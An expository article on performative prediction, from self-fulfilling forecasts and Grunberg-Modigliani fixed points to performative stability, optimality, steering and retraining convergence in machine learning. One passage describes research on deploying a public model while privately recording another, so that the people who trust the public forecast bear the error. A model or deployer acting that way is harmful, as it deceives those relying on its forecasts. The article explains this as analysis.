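# Performative prediction: forecasts and AI recommendations that change their own outcomes

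## Can a public prediction be right if people react to it?

A performative prediction is one that causally influences the outcome it predicts. Forecasts of elections, prices and traffic can be performative, because the people whose behaviour is being forecast may hear the forecast and act on it. The output of a machine-learning system can also be performative. When a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip, the platform displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. This example comes from *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of the mathematics that computer scientists have developed for such cases since 2020. Economists and sociologists took up the problem much earlier, and one of their main questions was whether a forecast can still be right when people hear it and respond to it.

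### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

The standard example is a bank run. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton told a parable about the Last National Bank, which was flourishing in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors who believe it queue to withdraw their savings, the queues frighten more depositors, and after two days the bank really is insolvent. Merton insisted that the bank had been sound and would have survived for many years without the rumour.

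Traffic forecasts tend to be self-defeating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that if a navigation service predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to it and the traffic there rises.

A self-fulfilling prediction makes the outcome it predicts more likely than if nobody had made the prediction, and a self-defeating prediction makes it less likely. Both terms describe a prediction's effect on the outcome, which is separate from whether the prediction turns out to be right. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is accurate without being self-fulfilling, because the sun would have risen anyway. If a critic's prediction that a film will flop keeps some people at home, it is self-fulfilling to that extent, even if the film does well.

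Merton thought that such effects were peculiar to human affairs, and contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by astronomers' predictions. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed. His counterexample was a fire-control system, the machinery that aims weapons, which obeys only natural laws. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) tried to rebut it. The dispute matters little for the definition above, because a prediction is performative if there is a causal path from it to the outcome, whether through people or machines.

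In practice, it is hard to compare what happened after a prediction with what would have happened without it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives the example of a teacher who believes that a student has great ability, therefore teaches her better, and then sees her do well. If the student would have done badly had the teacher thought her mediocre, the belief produced the result. If she would have done just as well, the belief merely reflected existing talent. An observer who sees only the high expectation and the high marks cannot tell which of these happened. This is why Merton wrote of a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the course of events as proof that he was right all along.

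White trade unionists in Merton's America kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers then had few jobs open to them except those of strikers. Merton reported that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black members. That comparison is decent evidence that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, but weaker evidence that the belief caused the exclusion. Biggs raises the same doubt about another of Merton's cases, the denial of schooling to Black children. He suspects that the belief in their inferiority rationalised a hatred that would have had the same effect without it.

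Biggs adds the condition that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is going on, as depositors do when they fail to see that their own withdrawals break the bank. He does not count British drivers keeping left because they expect other drivers to, since they know that this is the reason. The definition by comparison needs no such condition, because a forecast can raise the chance of its own outcome even when everybody understands how.

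The philosopher J. L. Austin used "performative" for utterances that perform an act, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. The sociologist Michel Callon later argued that economic theories help to constitute the markets they describe, and Donald MacKenzie, also a sociologist, sorted such claims by strength. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) summarises his categories. Performativity is "generic" when people merely use a model, "effective" when the model changes their behaviour, and "Barnesian" (after Barry Barnes) when it makes the world resemble the model. The usual example of Barnesian performativity, which is close to the older idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, is the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options. The formula shaped how traders behaved and so helped to make itself true. (This Merton is the economist Robert C. Merton,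 the sociologist's son.) If a forecast of heavy traffic leads drivers to avoid a road and leaves it empty, the forecast is effective but not Barnesian, because it changes behaviour in a way that makes it wrong.

### Forecasts and recommendations

Unlike a simple forecast ("this will happen"), a recommendation ("do this, and it will go well") contains a conditional forecast of what will follow if the person acts. It also prompts the action by which people will later judge it.

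Suppose an adviser tells a job applicant to choose one firm over another because she will be happier there. She takes the job and is happy. The conditional forecast that she would be happy at this firm has come true, but nobody has observed how happy she would have been at the other. If she had ignored the advice, nobody could have checked the forecast about the recommended firm. The advice may also have contributed to her happiness directly, if it gave her confidence that made the first months easier. The placebo response is a well-studied medical example of this effect, in which a patient feels less pain because she believes she has received a treatment that relieves it. "Take this and you will feel better" can therefore be self-fulfilling even among people who would have taken the tablet anyway.

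### Morgenstern's objection and the reply of 1954

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount his argument, any forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the predicted outcome and so invalidated the forecast. If a forecaster corrected her number to allow for this reaction, people would react to the corrected number too, and she would have to correct it again, and so on.

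In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a paper on this question, and Herbert Simon published another. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied elections, where a published forecast can draw voters towards the expected winner (the bandwagon effect) or the expected loser (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which influences nothing because the forecaster keeps it to herself, from a public prediction, which people hear and may act on. They accepted that a public prediction changes behaviour, and asked under what conditions it would still come true.

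Write p for the announced prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It might be a candidate's share of the vote, the fraction of a road's capacity in use, or the probability of some event. The response function R gives, for each announced p, the outcome (or its probability) that follows. A public prediction is right when

R(p) = p,

and a p with this property is a fixed point of R. Where p is a probability, "right" means that over many such occasions the event would occur with the frequency announced.

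A fixed point must exist if the outcome always stays between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. Let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the announcement. Then g cannot be negative at p = 0, because the outcome is at least 0, and cannot be positive at p = 1, because the outcome is at most 1. If g is zero at either end, that end is a fixed point. Otherwise, g is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero somewhere in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to several quantities at once.

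In a bandwagon effect, a higher published forecast increases a candidate's share of the vote. Suppose a candidate would win 35% if nobody published a forecast, but publishing a predicted share p gives her an actual share of R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. A private prediction of 35% would be correct, but publishing it would raise her share to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.375, or 37.5%. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.5p gives p = 0.4, so a published forecast of 40% would be correct.

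Suppose drivers avoid a road in proportion to its congestion forecast, so that when the forecast is p, the fraction of the road that fills is R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p. Without a forecast, the road would be 60% full. Publishing a forecast of 0.6 would make it 50% full, so the forecast would be wrong. But a forecast of about 0.53 would be correct, because it solves p = 0.8 − 0.5p, even though a higher forecast always reduces traffic. Morgenstern was right that publication changes the outcome, but this does not mean every published forecast is wrong.

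R alone is not enough to work out how much a forecast changed the outcome. R(0) is the outcome after a forecast of zero is published, which is not the same as the outcome when no forecast is published, so the 35% and the 60% had to be given separately. In the election, the published 40% is exactly right, but publishing it added five points to the candidate's vote. Comparing the forecast with the result would not detect this increase, because the two match.

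### Several fixed points, or none

The proof guarantees at least one crossing of the diagonal, but there can be more than one. Suppose people go to a rally only if they expect company, and let p be the predicted turnout as a share of those who might come. A simple curve for the actual turnout is R(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1, so it would be correct to forecast that nobody, half or everybody will come. If the forecast is slightly above or below 0.5, though, turnout lands even further from 0.5. Announcing 0.6 produces a turnout of about 0.65, and announcing 0.4 produces about 0.35. Similarly, in Merton's bank example, "the bank will stand" and "the bank will fail" would each be right if all the depositors believed it.

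If R jumps, there may be no fixed point. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a minimal example in which an event's probability is p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most 0.5 and p − 0.01 when it is higher, so every forecast is off by 0.01. The gap can be much larger. Suppose a disaster has a 0.9 chance of happening, but a forecast above 0.5 triggers an official intervention that cuts the chance to 0.1. Then every forecast is off by at least 0.4.

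Continuity is always something of an idealisation, since votes change one whole voter at a time, but with many voters the steps are too small to matter. Cut-offs are common and can cause larger jumps. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold.

He fixes this by having the forecaster randomise. In the minimal example, the forecaster announces 0.5 half the time and a number just above 0.5 the other half, so the outcomes average out to the same value as the forecasts. This saves the theorem but weakens the meaning of "right". In the disaster example, the same method would make forecasts and outcomes both average about one half, even though each announcement would be wrong by 0.4.

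*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a general model of exchange under uncertainty. It found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. In 1986, Grunberg still held that at least one correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. The 1954 result shows that a correct public forecast is possible in principle, but whether one exists for a given economy depends on how people respond.

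### Which fixed point, and who can find it

When several predictions would be right, the forecaster cannot tell from the response function alone which to announce. In the rally example, she can predict a full square or an empty one and be right either way. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, relates this to the kinds of people in the audience. His "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam. His "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a run. In his model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not. She then needs credibility more than insight into the world. If a significant share of the audience are hermits, the obstacle is again the ordinary difficulty of forecasting, and she can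 make a correct public prediction as long as she can make a correct private one.

Proving that a fixed point exists does not show how to find it. To find it, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know R, which requires knowing every equation in the model, including how much her audience will believe her. Each degree of belief gives a different R and so a different correct prediction. Palacio-Vera concludes that public forecasters might never find a correct prediction even when one exists.

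The forecaster could look for the correct forecast by trial and error, each time announcing the outcome that followed her last forecast. This would work on the road above. Starting from 0.6, she would see 0.5, then 0.55, then 0.525, getting closer to about 0.53. But suppose drivers reacted more strongly, so that R(p) = 1 − p. A first forecast of 0.2 would lead to 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 would lead back to 0.2, and she would alternate between the two forever, although 0.5 would be correct. The endless corrections that seem to support Morgenstern's pessimism can therefore occur even when a correct forecast exists.

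Perdomo proves that a cleverer procedure always works, in a restricted sense. The forecaster makes predictions over many rounds and observes what follows each. In one version, she starts each round by weighting her past errors by how closely the earlier cases and forecasts resemble the present ones, and picks the number at which the weighted errors cancel. She then draws at random from the forecasting rules she used along the way. Her average error, on whatever set of checks she chose in advance, shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. She doesn't need to know R, and R can have jumps anywhere. She does need a long run of comparable cases that respond in the same way, which a hospital or a school district may well have, but someone forecasting the next recession or the fate of one particular bank does not.

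A correct public prediction can still be undesirable. The failure of Merton's bank is a fixed point, but it ruins the depositors. A fixed point can also be bad for forecast accuracy, as Perdomo shows with the same minimal example. His randomised forecast stays around 0.5 and the event happens about half the time, so forecasts and outcomes agree on average, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell when the event will occur. Its expected squared error (the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) is about 0.25, as bad as any forecast can do in that example. Announcing exactly 0 or 1 is not a fixed point, but its expected squared error is only 0.01, because the announcement makes the event almost impossible or almost certain, respectively.

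## What is a good model when the model changes the data?

In Perdomo's minimal example, judging forecasts by their average agreement with events gives a different ranking from judging them by squared error. This conflict arises on a larger scale in machine learning, where a bank or video platform uses one model to make predictions about thousands of people, any of whom may react. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020), the paper that founded the field, defined a separate standard for each ranking and called the two standards stability and optimality.

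### From one distribution to many

A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. In a credit-scoring model, they might be the weights on income, debts and past payments. Each data point z consists of some features x (what the bank knows about an applicant) and an outcome y (whether she repaid). A loss function ℓ(z; θ) sets the penalty for the model's prediction on that data point, for example the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution D, and looks for the parameters with the lowest expected loss, or risk:

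Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

Performativity breaks the assumption that D stays the same whichever model the bank adopts. If a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank may charge her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants may also change their own features, for example by paying bills differently once they learn what the bank looks at. Perdomo and colleagues therefore replaced D with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using each model. The map plays the same role as the response function R(p) for a single public forecast, but its output is a distribution instead of one number.

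Most results about the map need a limit on how fast it can change. The map is ε-sensitive if, for any two sets of parameters θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line distance between the parameters, and W is the Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth spread over the possible data points, W is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. A small ε means similar models lead to similar data. If ε is zero, the model has no effect on the data and the problem is ordinary supervised learning.

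A cut-off can make the response to a single forecast jump, but its effect across a population is often milder. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives the example of a government that subsidises everybody whose poverty score is below a threshold. Moving the threshold slightly changes the treatment only of people whose scores are close to it, so the sensitivity depends on how many such people there are.

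### Stability and optimality

Once deployed, a model faces data that it helped to produce. Its expected loss on those data is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The parameters appear twice, because they affect both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produces itself. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) puts the two conditions side by side as inequalities. Writing θₛ for a stable model and θₒ for an optimal one, they must hold for every alternative θ:

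Stability: PR(θₛ) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ))

Optimality: PR(θₒ) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is stable if no alternative has lower risk on the data that the model's own deployment produced. Retraining on that data gives the same model back, so a stable model is a fixed point of retraining. A model is optimal if its risk on the data it produces is no higher than any alternative's risk on the data that alternative would produce if deployed. Neither property implies the other, but an optimal model's performative risk is never higher than a stable model's.

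In the earlier election and road examples, the two standards select the same forecast. Publishing 40% produces a vote share of 40%, so the error is zero and no other forecast can have a lower one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the standards can select different models because machine learning does not assume that perfect prediction is possible. Even the best model usually leaves some error, and the amount can depend on which model is in use.

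There may also be no stable model, even when an optimal one exists, just as a response function that jumps may have no fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the map is ε-sensitive, the parameters come from a closed and bounded range, and the loss is continuous and convex in θ (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips). Choosing between models at random does not always solve the problem. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) constructs a nonconvex loss for which no mixture of models is even approximately stable.

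### The biased coin

The standard worked example, also from the 2020 paper, is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Each flip comes with a feature X, which is either 1 or −1. The model's forecast is that the coin will land heads with probability 1/2 + θX, so θ is the distance between the forecast and 50%. The actual chance of heads is

1/2 + (μ + εθ)X.

The number μ is the bias the coin would have if forecasts had no effect, and ε is the strength of the effect. When ε is positive, the forecasts are self-fulfilling. ε is also the sensitivity of this distribution map, so if ε = 0.2, raising θ by 0.1 changes the result of two flips in a hundred. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) retells the example with loans, where X describes an applicant, heads means that she repays, and the bank's model influences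 how she behaves.

The loss is squared error, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. If a coin lands heads with probability p and the forecast is f, the expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (p − f)².

The quantity p(1 − p) is the coin's noise, which no forecast can remove, and (p − f)² is the misfit between the forecast and the true chance. Now suppose that the forecaster has deployed a model with parameter φ, and that somebody tests another model, θ, on the resulting flips. Since X² = 1, the expected loss is the same for both values of X:

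Risk(θ, D(φ)) = 1/4 − (μ + εφ)² + (μ + εφ − θ)².

To find the stable model, hold the coin fixed by holding φ fixed. Only the misfit depends on θ, and it is zero when θ = μ + εφ. A stable model has to be the best fit to its own flips, so φ must equal θ. This gives θ = μ + εθ, and therefore

θₛ = μ/(1 − ε).

To find the optimal model, set φ equal to θ before minimising, because the coin will change along with the forecast. Multiplying out the squares gives

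PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The slope of this curve is −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ. As long as ε is below 1/2, the minimum is where the slope is zero:

θₒ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

This example uses flips with X = 1, where μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. The table includes a third model, which the forecaster fitted in advance to flips made while every forecast was 50%.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Performative risk |
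|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted in advance | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model predicts the chance of heads exactly. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads by nearly seven percentage points but still has the lower loss.

Exaggeration reduces the total error because it makes the coin more predictable. A fair coin has the most noise, 0.25, and the noise falls as the coin becomes more lopsided. When the forecaster switches from the stable model to the optimal one, the misfit rises from zero to 0.0044, but the noise falls by about twice as much, from 0.1875 to 0.1789.

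The same result holds whenever μ and ε are both positive. If a forecaster who is exactly right starts to exaggerate slightly, the misfit grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the noise falls roughly in proportion to it. For a small enough exaggeration, the noise therefore falls by more than the misfit grows. If forecasts are self-defeating, so that ε is negative, the forecaster does better by understating. With ε = −0.2, the stable forecast is 66.7%, but the optimal forecast is 64.3%, which leaves the actual chance at 67.1%. When forecasts have no influence, an honest forecast minimizes expected squared error, so the incentive to misstate comes entirely from ε.

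### Learning and steering

A model can therefore lower its loss either by describing the data better or by producing data that are easier to describe. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate the two by starting from the model currently in use, φ, and writing the performative risk of a new model θ as

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The equation holds by cancellation. Risk(θ, D(φ)) measures how well the new model would do if the data stayed as they are, and reducing it is learning. The difference in brackets is the change in loss caused by the shift in the data, and making it negative is steering.

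Suppose the forecaster replaces the stable coin model with the optimal one, which forecasts 83.3%. On the existing flips, the new model has a loss of 0.1944, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model. Deploying it changes the coin, which lowers the loss by 0.0111 to 0.1833. Judged by learning alone, the new model is worse by 0.0069. Steering offsets that increase and accounts for the entire net improvement of 0.0042.

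Steering can also occur without exaggeration. If all forecasts start at 50%, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when X = 1, and the loss is 0.25. Moving to the stable forecast of 75% would cut the loss to 0.2125 if the coin stayed at 70%. But the coin also moves to 75%, so the loss falls to 0.1875. Steering accounts for two-fifths of the improvement, even though the final forecast is exactly right and the forecaster may not have intended to influence the outcome. This calculation also depends on the starting model, so it makes little sense to say how much a model steers without naming the model it is compared with.

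Hardt and colleagues give a more realistic case. A video platform could learn to predict better which videos will be popular, or it could reward creators for making consistent videos, whose audiences are easier to predict. Training on past data only teaches the platform to predict, while choosing a model by running live experiments also lets it find profitable ways to steer behaviour. How much it could gain depends on its performative power, their measure of how far a firm can change people's behaviour.

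Steering the coin makes the forecaster less accurate, because the forecast that influences the coin is also the one that gets scored. An institution can avoid this problem by disclosing one model and privately using another, a situation that Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues analyse. Suppose the coin forecaster publicly announces 100% when X = 1, which raises the chance of heads to 80%. If she privately records a forecast of 80%, her private forecast matches the true chance of heads, and her loss is 0.16, lower than any single model can achieve. The people who trusted the public forecast bear the error instead. The paper proves that such pairs of models can beat the ordinary optimum more generally, and suggests that deployers have both the incentive and the means to use them.

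### How far apart the two can be

For weak performative effects, the stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

‖θₒ − θₛ‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

under three assumptions. The distribution map is ε-sensitive. The loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance between data points. And the loss is γ-strongly convex in θ, which implies that moving a distance d away from the best-fitting parameters, on fixed data, raises the risk by at least γd²/2.

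The proof compares how much worse the optimal model fits the stable model's data with how much it can gain by steering the data. Let d be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, the optimal model has a loss at least γd²/2 higher than the stable model's. Switching to the optimal model's own data moves the distribution by at most εd, which lowers its loss by at most Lεd. When each model is judged on the data it produces, the optimal model does at least as well as the stable one, so this reduction must be at least as large as the original gap. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and dividing both sides by γd/2 gives the bound d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

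For the coin, θ is restricted to between −1/2 and 1/2 so that every forecast is a valid probability. Then L = 1 and γ = 2, so the bound is 0.2 when ε = 0.2. The actual distance is about 0.083.

The bound is less reassuring when L is large or the effect is strong. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of all, even when the loss is strongly convex and the stable model is unique. The gap between it and the optimum can be as large as one likes. In their example, the data point z always equals εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2, where β is a positive constant. Substituting εθ for z gives

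PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

The only stable model is θ = 0, unless ε = γ/β. If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the number in brackets is negative, so the stable model has the highest risk of any model. With γ = β = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, the stable model has a risk of 0 and the best models have a risk of −0.25. The distance bound is 1.5, which excludes no models because every permitted model is within 1 of the stable one.

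The loss in this example can be negative and does not measure prediction error, so it might look like a mathematical curiosity. But Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic get the same result from the biased coin by setting μ to zero. The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = 1/4 + (1 − 2ε)θ².

Now X is unrelated to the coin unless the forecasts create a connection. The stable model correctly forecasts 50% for every flip and has a loss of 0.25. If ε is above 1/2, every other model has a lower loss. At ε = 0.75, a forecaster could announce 100% when X = 1 and 0% when X = −1. The actual chances would become 87.5% and 12.5%. Her loss would be 0.125, half that of the stable model, even though each forecast would be off by 12.5 percentage points. Swapping the two forecasts would give the same loss.

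Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic explain this by splitting a model's performative risk into two parts. The first is the model's excess loss over the best possible fit to the data it produces. The second is the "easiness" of those data, meaning the loss that even the best fit would leave. Stability makes the first part zero, but the second can still be large. An effect of 0.75 is strong, since raising the forecast by ten points raises the chance of heads by seven and a half. But it is still weak enough for retraining to settle on the stable model, so a forecaster who conscientiously updates on new data can end up with the worst model available.

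### Checking a model against its own data

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple way to check whether a model is stable, which is to collect data while it is in use and fit the best model to those data. Apart from sampling error, the current model is stable if the new one does no better on them. Optimality has no comparable check, because other models would have produced different data.

Suppose a forecaster announces 75% when X = 1, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. This happens when μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, in which case the optimal forecast is 83.3%. It also happens when μ = 0.25 and ε = 0, but then 75% is optimal. No number of flips under the 75% forecast can distinguish the two cases.

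The data can even make a worse model look better. In the earlier coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, a forecaster who has deployed the optimal model announces 83.3% but sees heads 76.7% of the time, so the model looks overconfident. On that data, lowering the forecast to 76.7% would cut her loss from 0.1833 to 0.1789. But when she lowers it, the coin becomes less lopsided and her loss rises to 0.186.

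Miller and colleagues compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear their own views repeated and don't know how those views would fare elsewhere. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains more formally that stability is a property of a single model, whereas certifying optimality requires comparing every possible model on the data each would produce. In practice, a forecaster needs to try different models or make assumptions about how people respond.

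### What the framework leaves out

In the distribution map, the data depend only on the deployed model, so a bank that deploys the same model in two different years should see the same distribution of applicants and repayments both times. A recession that raised defaults under every model would violate this assumption, and a bank that used the framework anyway might blame its model for the recession's effects.

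As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the map also assumes that people always react to a model as if it were the first one deployed, and the framework doesn't specify how long they take. Traffic may adjust to a navigation system within hours, but borrowers may need years to work out how a lender's model treats them. Some effects also persist after the prediction that caused them is withdrawn. If a rumour starts a run that closes a bank, withdrawing the rumour does not reopen the bank.

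Later work lets the current distribution depend on the previous one. In Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic's simple version, each round's distribution is a blend of the previous round's, with weight 1 − δ, and D(θ), with weight δ. If δ is 0.1, about 35% of the original distribution remains after ten rounds with the same model. An evaluation in the first few rounds would mostly measure how well the model fits a population that has not yet reacted to it.

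Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying many models in the real world, which would be expensive and sometimes unethical. Researchers instead use invented data, or add an invented response to real data. The theorems hold whenever their assumptions do, but these experiments are weak evidence about how large ε is for an actual bank or platform. Most people also don't know a model's parameters and usually react to its predictions, so two models with different parameters but identical outputs would normally have the same effect. The general definition does not guarantee this.

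Finally, a model with low performative risk is not necessarily good for the people whose outcomes it predicts. Take the loan version of the coin, with μ = ε = 0.2. If the model forecasts 50% for everyone, 70% of applicants with X = 1 repay, and 30% of those with X = −1. The optimal model raises the first rate to 76.7% and lowers the second to 23.3%. Both changes reduce squared error equally, because they make repayment more predictable by the same amount.

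The mathematics allows other losses. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, note that a loss can encourage favourable outcomes as well as accurate predictions, and Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic suggest subtracting a bonus for good outcomes from the prediction error. They add that the loss could depend on outcomes alone. All models would then have the same loss on any fixed set of data, so every model would be stable and only steering could reduce the loss.

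But changing the loss may not be enough. If the two kinds of loan applicant are equally common, a bonus for each repayment doesn't change which coin model is optimal. The model has only one parameter, and any value that raises repayment in one group lowers it by the same amount in the other, so half of all applicants repay whatever value the bank chooses. To raise repayment overall, the bank would need a model that can treat the two groups separately.

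## Does retraining settle down, and can the best model be found?

If a model changes the data, refitting it to the new data changes the data again. Companies often retrain a model when its accuracy drops, and they may not notice that their last update caused part of the drop. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining settles on a stable model. An optimal model is harder to find, because data collected under one model don't show how people would react to another.

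### The retraining theorem

Each round of retraining takes the data that the current model θₜ has produced and finds the best fit to them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

The 2020 theorem makes three assumptions. The distribution map is ε-sensitive, so a small change in the model makes only a small change in the data. The loss is γ-strongly convex, which means that on fixed data the slope of the risk changes by at least γ for each unit that the parameters move. And the loss is β-smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β for each unit that either the parameters or the data point moves. If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model θₛ, and every round of retraining brings the forecaster closer to it:

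‖θₜ₊₁ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θₜ − θₛ‖.

For the biased coin with squared error, β and γ are both 2, so each round of retraining multiplies the gap to the stable value by ε. With μ = ε = 0.2, a forecaster who starts at θ = 0 moves to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching the stable value of 0.25. Her forecast of heads when X = 1 rises from 50% to 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%. If ε were 0.9, each round would close only a tenth of the gap.

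To see why the theorem holds, compare two deployed models, φ and φ′. Let a be the best fit to D(φ) and b the best fit to D(φ′). On D(φ′), the risk curve is flat at b, because b is its lowest point. Replacing D(φ′) with D(φ) moves the data by at most ε‖φ − φ′‖, so by smoothness the slope at b can now be at most βε‖φ − φ′‖. But on D(φ) the curve is flat at a, and strong convexity makes it steepen by at least γ for each unit away from a. The slope at b is therefore at least γ‖a − b‖. Both statements can hold only if

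γ‖a − b‖ ≤ βε‖φ − φ′‖.

Dividing by γ shows that when εβ/γ is below 1, the two new models are closer together than the two old ones. Choosing θₛ as φ′ gives the theorem's inequality, since the best fit to a stable model's data is the same model. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would leave both where they are and yet bring them closer together. At least one must exist because the steps shrink by a constant factor, so the sequence of models closes in on a limit. (This sketch ignores best fits at the edge of the permitted range, which the full proof covers.)

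### When retraining fails

Perdomo and colleagues show with small examples that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is missing. Suppose the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is (y − θ)², and the outcome y is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. The outcome jumps at one half, so no ε limits its sensitivity to θ. A forecaster who announces 1 sees an outcome of 0, announces 0, sees 1, and alternates between the two forever. No stable model exists. The optimal model is θ = 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, but retraining keeps deploying 0 and 1, which both have the highest possible loss of 1.

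Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to settle even when the model's effect on the data is tiny. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes y equal εθ, where β and ε are positive. For any fixed nonzero y, the loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. If the deployed θ is even slightly positive, y is positive and the best fit is −1. That makes y negative, so the next best fit is 1, and the model keeps alternating between the two however small ε is. The only stable model is θ = 0, and the forecaster never reaches it unless she starts there.

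A loss can also be strongly convex but have a kink, where its slope jumps. In one example, retraining makes the model alternate between 2 and −1/(2ε), or between 2 and −5 when ε = 0.1. Weaker effects (smaller ε) therefore produce larger swings.

Finally, the effect can be too strong for retraining to settle. If the loss is (y − θ)² and y = 1 + εθ, then γ/β is 1 and retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. At ε = 1, there is no stable model, and retraining from 0 gives 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. At ε = 2, there is a stable model at θ = −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3 and 7, moving further from it each time.

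The earlier traffic forecaster, who alternated between 0.2 and 0.8 when drivers responded by R(p) = 1 − p, was also exactly at the limit. Moving only halfway towards the observed traffic would have taken her from 0.2 to the correct forecast of 0.5 in one step. But smaller steps don't help when y = 1 + θ, because the outcome is always one unit above the forecast, so the forecast keeps rising. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, prove that γ/β is also the exact limit for gradient descent, which replaces the full refit with a small step towards lower loss. A suitable step size leads to the stable model below this limit, but at or above it there are some problems that no choice of step sizes solves.

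### A simulation with loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank. They used records of 18,357 people from a credit-scoring data set on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. About 45% of these people had defaulted. The bank predicts default from ten features using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. An added penalty on large weights makes the loss strongly convex.

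The applicants know the bank's weights and can change three of their features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many property loans they have. Each applicant wants a lower predicted risk but pays a cost that grows with the square of the change. The best response is to replace each changeable feature x with

x − εθ,

where θ is the bank's weight on that feature. If the weight on open credit lines is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, every applicant lowers that feature by 0.05 standard deviations. A larger ε means that features are cheaper to change. Whether an applicant repays stays the same throughout, so the applicants are only gaming the score.

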